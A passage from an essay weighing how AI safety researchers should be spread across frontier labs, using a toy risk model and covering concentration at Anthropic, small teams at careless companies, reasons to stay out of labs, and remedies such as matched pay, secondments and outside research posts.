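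If A is 80% likely to be decisive, the best split is about 47 to 13. In general, the ratio of 20 + *n* at A to 20 + *n* at B should equal the square root of the odds that A is decisive, so odds of 4 to 1 give a ratio of 2 to 1. Even at those odds, sending everyone to A is no better than splitting them equally. Sending everyone to A is best only when A is at least 94% likely to be decisive. Someone who wants nearly all safety researchers at Anthropic would therefore have to be extremely confident that it will be decisive, unless they reject one of the other assumptions.

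If half of each lab's work reaches the other, the even split is only slightly better, because B gets half the benefit of A's 50 people without employing them. If all of the work reached the other lab, the risk would be 5% however people were divided. Half seems too high for some kinds of work. Published methods spread easily, but company rules seem to get weaker when other labs adopt them. *Have we already lost?* points out that many of the safety policies that followed Anthropic's were substantially less strict.

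The bottom row is close to Ray's picture of one actually good lab. Thirty people at each lab achieve nothing, so somebody should build at least one team that works. But the case for concentrating researchers depends on having too few for two such teams. With 80 people, a 40–40 split would reduce the risk to 2%, while 50–30 would leave it at 11%. The field has been growing quickly, and as it grows, the same reasoning can favor spreading researchers across labs.

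We can also use the model to test the claim that researchers achieve more at Anthropic. If colleagues make each other more productive, and the ten people at B are no less productive than before, a 50–10 split would match an even one only if each person in the team of 50 achieved 2.6 times as much as in a team of 30. Nothing in the research on star scientists suggests an effect that large for a whole team.

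If better access to compute doubles what each researcher achieves at A, the best split becomes 27 at A and 33 at B. This is because A now needs fewer people to reach the same level of safety.

The answer reverses if half of each lab's work also reaches the other, and all 60 should then join A. Somebody who moves from B to A takes one unit of work away from B but produces two at A, one of which reaches B. B loses nothing and A gains. The case for one strong team is therefore best when researchers do much better work there and much of that work spreads, since neither condition is enough by itself.

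### Strengthening the best-governed leader

In June 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, argued for strengthening the best-governed leading lab. The illustration so far treats each lab's chance of being decisive as fixed, but safety researchers could change it, because work like RLHF also improves a lab's products. If having 50 of the 60 researchers raised lab A's chance of being decisive from 50% to 70%, the expected risk would fall to 8.0%, the same as with an even split.

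A larger lead might also give the best-governed lab time to be careful. This matters at Anthropic because its pause policy now depends on having a lead.

Concentrating safety researchers at the best-governed lab requires somebody to work out which lab that is, and a lab can weaken its rules later, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Researchers who had joined because of the lab's governance would then have to decide whether to leave, possibly giving up unvested shares. If the lab's lead grew, rivals might also cut corners to catch up, which would raise the risk at every other lab.

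Andy Konwinski objected to concentration itself in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He co-founded the data company Databricks and now funds academic AI research, so he has a stake in a more open field. He noted that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems built on them. He saw the concentration of talented researchers in a few closed labs as part of the same problem. In his view, it was never inevitable that the internet would be open, even though it began as a research network with open protocols.

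His concern is partly about who controls AI, which an estimate of accident risk leaves out. Even the safest lab could be too powerful for anyone to check. But wider access to frontier models would let more people misuse them, so his argument supports giving outside researchers access more strongly than it supports releasing everything.

### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, considered an AI company that is in a rush and doesn't take misalignment seriously. He thought that even about ten worried employees could substantially reduce the danger there, but they would have to choose measures that are cheap, need little compute and don't get in their colleagues' way.

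The illustration supports him. Ten people joining a lab with no safety researchers cut its risk from 20% to 13.3%. That is about nine times the reduction from ten people joining a lab that already has 50, where risk falls from 5.7% to 5.0%.

The argument for sending safety researchers to a careless company assumes that the company will let them do their jobs. Almost any useful safeguard makes work harder for somebody, and at a company in a hurry that person can usually get it removed. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got all the compute it had been promised. Ten researchers who are good at office politics might do much better at such a company than ten chosen at random from the field.

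Still, Joe Carlsmith valued work like this even though he chose Anthropic, and the people who can do it may be hard to replace. That also matters when a researcher is deciding whether to leave. A safety researcher who is miserable at a careless lab may be one of very few people there who would notice a serious problem, whereas many others could take over from someone who leaves Anthropic. But a researcher who is too unhappy to work well isn't protecting anyone, and it would be unfair to expect everyone to stay at a lab that makes them miserable.

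### Reasons not to join any frontier lab

Some critics think Xu and his opponents are arguing about the wrong choice. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at any frontier lab. Its author argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people, and doubts that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds, even one who resisted the company's incentives. A researcher who did find something important might also be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

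The disagreement is partly about how the benefit of adding a safety researcher changes as a lab's team grows. In the illustration, the 31st safety researcher at a lab lowers its risk by about 0.16 percentage points. If the true figure is zero, any help that person gives to the lab's progress makes joining harmful.

Safety research can speed up AI development by making it more profitable. Wei Dai, replying to Xu's post on control, argued that better control methods would make AI more economically useful, accelerate the race and make a pause even harder. Another participant was very sceptical. They thought AI progress might be about 5% faster if everyone who might work on control did capabilities research instead, and that control research itself should speed it up far less. RLHF is the best example supporting Dai's argument, but many safety techniques, such as tests for hidden deception, have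 no obvious use in selling a chatbot.

Safety researchers might also make a dangerous company look respectable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained that the careers group 80,000 Hours had listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic with descriptions that overstated how careful the companies had been about safety. A well-known safety team could mislead customers and regulators in the same way.

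In the illustration, 30 safety researchers cut a lab's risk from 20% to 8%. The reputation they give the company would cancel this benefit if it raised the underlying risk from 20% to 50%, for example by persuading a government not to regulate. For a team of ten, a rise to 30% would be enough. Small teams are therefore more likely to do net harm by providing cover, which weakens Shlegeris's argument when a company mainly wants its ten people for show.

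80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* takes a position in between. It describes working at such a company as an important option for someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risks, but says that the impact is hard to assess, that the work could do substantial harm, and that people should probably avoid some roles. This seems more sensible than one rule for everyone, because designing tests for deception and making training runs faster may have opposite effects on risk, even within the same company.

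### Working outside the labs

Xu himself thought that choosing between Anthropic and DeepMind probably mattered less than choosing between a frontier lab and somewhere else. He worried, among other things, that if AI caused a disaster that humanity survived, people might see former lab employees as corrupted, much as some climate campaigners might see someone who had tried to reduce emissions from inside an oil company.

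A commenter replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, had moved successfully from labs to nonprofits or government. Xu answered that he was talking about a future disaster, and didn't think anyone on a safety team had that reputation yet. Their moves are therefore consistent with his argument, but it's hard to plan a career around a public reaction that may never come.

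Labs have compute and unreleased models that outside organizations usually lack. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that labs can spend money flexibly, for example on contractors. An outside researcher may therefore get less done, but their work can be useful to every lab.

In the illustration, suppose 20 of the 60 researchers leave to work outside, ten from each of the two labs. Each lab is exactly as safe as before if it can use half of the outsiders' work, because that replaces the ten people it lost. With four equal labs, each would lose only five people, so a quarter of the outsiders' work would be enough. Labs could easily use that share of work on general tools and evaluations, but not of work on monitoring that depends on one company's code.

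### Matched pay, secondments and outside posts

If safety researchers are now spread too unevenly, there are several ways to correct this without telling anyone where to work. The table starts from 50 people at lab A and 10 at lab B, with each lab equally likely to be decisive.

| Remedy | Result | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 at A, 10 at B | 9.5% |
| B matches A's pay, and ten people move | 40 at A, 20 at B | 8.3% |
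| A lends B five people | 45 at A, 15 at B | 8.8% |
| A funder pays for ten new outside posts | 50 at A, 10 at B, and 10 outsiders whose work is half usable by each lab | 8.4% |

Nobody has to achieve a perfectly even split. Moving ten people gets about four-fifths of the benefit of moving 20.

Matching pay is the simplest remedy, and a company like Google could afford it. But it would cost more than the new recruits' salaries, because existing staff would expect the same pay. If B had to pay all 20 of its safety researchers an extra $500,000 a year to attract ten of them, it would spend an extra $10 million a year, or $1 million per recruit. Anthropic could also raise its offers, in which case both labs might pay more without anyone moving. And money won't attract someone who distrusts a company's leaders. DeepMind might do better to offer what its critics say is missing, such as more compute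 for safety teams and fewer internal obstacles.

Secondments, in which a lab lends staff to another organisation for a fixed period, could let safety researchers work elsewhere without giving up their employer or their equity. Anthropic could send a few researchers to work on monitoring at another lab for six months. They would bring practical skills that papers can't convey, and each would make more difference at a lab with few other safety researchers. The difficulty is protecting trade secrets, since companies already worry about embedded evaluators, who don't work for a competitor. A lab might accept someone from the UK AI Security Institute or METR more readily than someone from Anthropic, although those bodies have few people to spare. Secondees also lose their influence at the host lab when they leave.

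Philanthropists, governments or Anthropic employees who have become rich could create research posts outside the labs without any agreement between rival companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews three companies' safety research and analyzes the companies' incentives. A funder could use the same approach to find topics that companies have little reason to study. The posts would be more useful with compute and access to unreleased models, which the labs would have to provide.

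New outside researchers would help a lab like Anthropic immediately, because it has people who can read and use their work. A company with no safety staff would need to hire some first.
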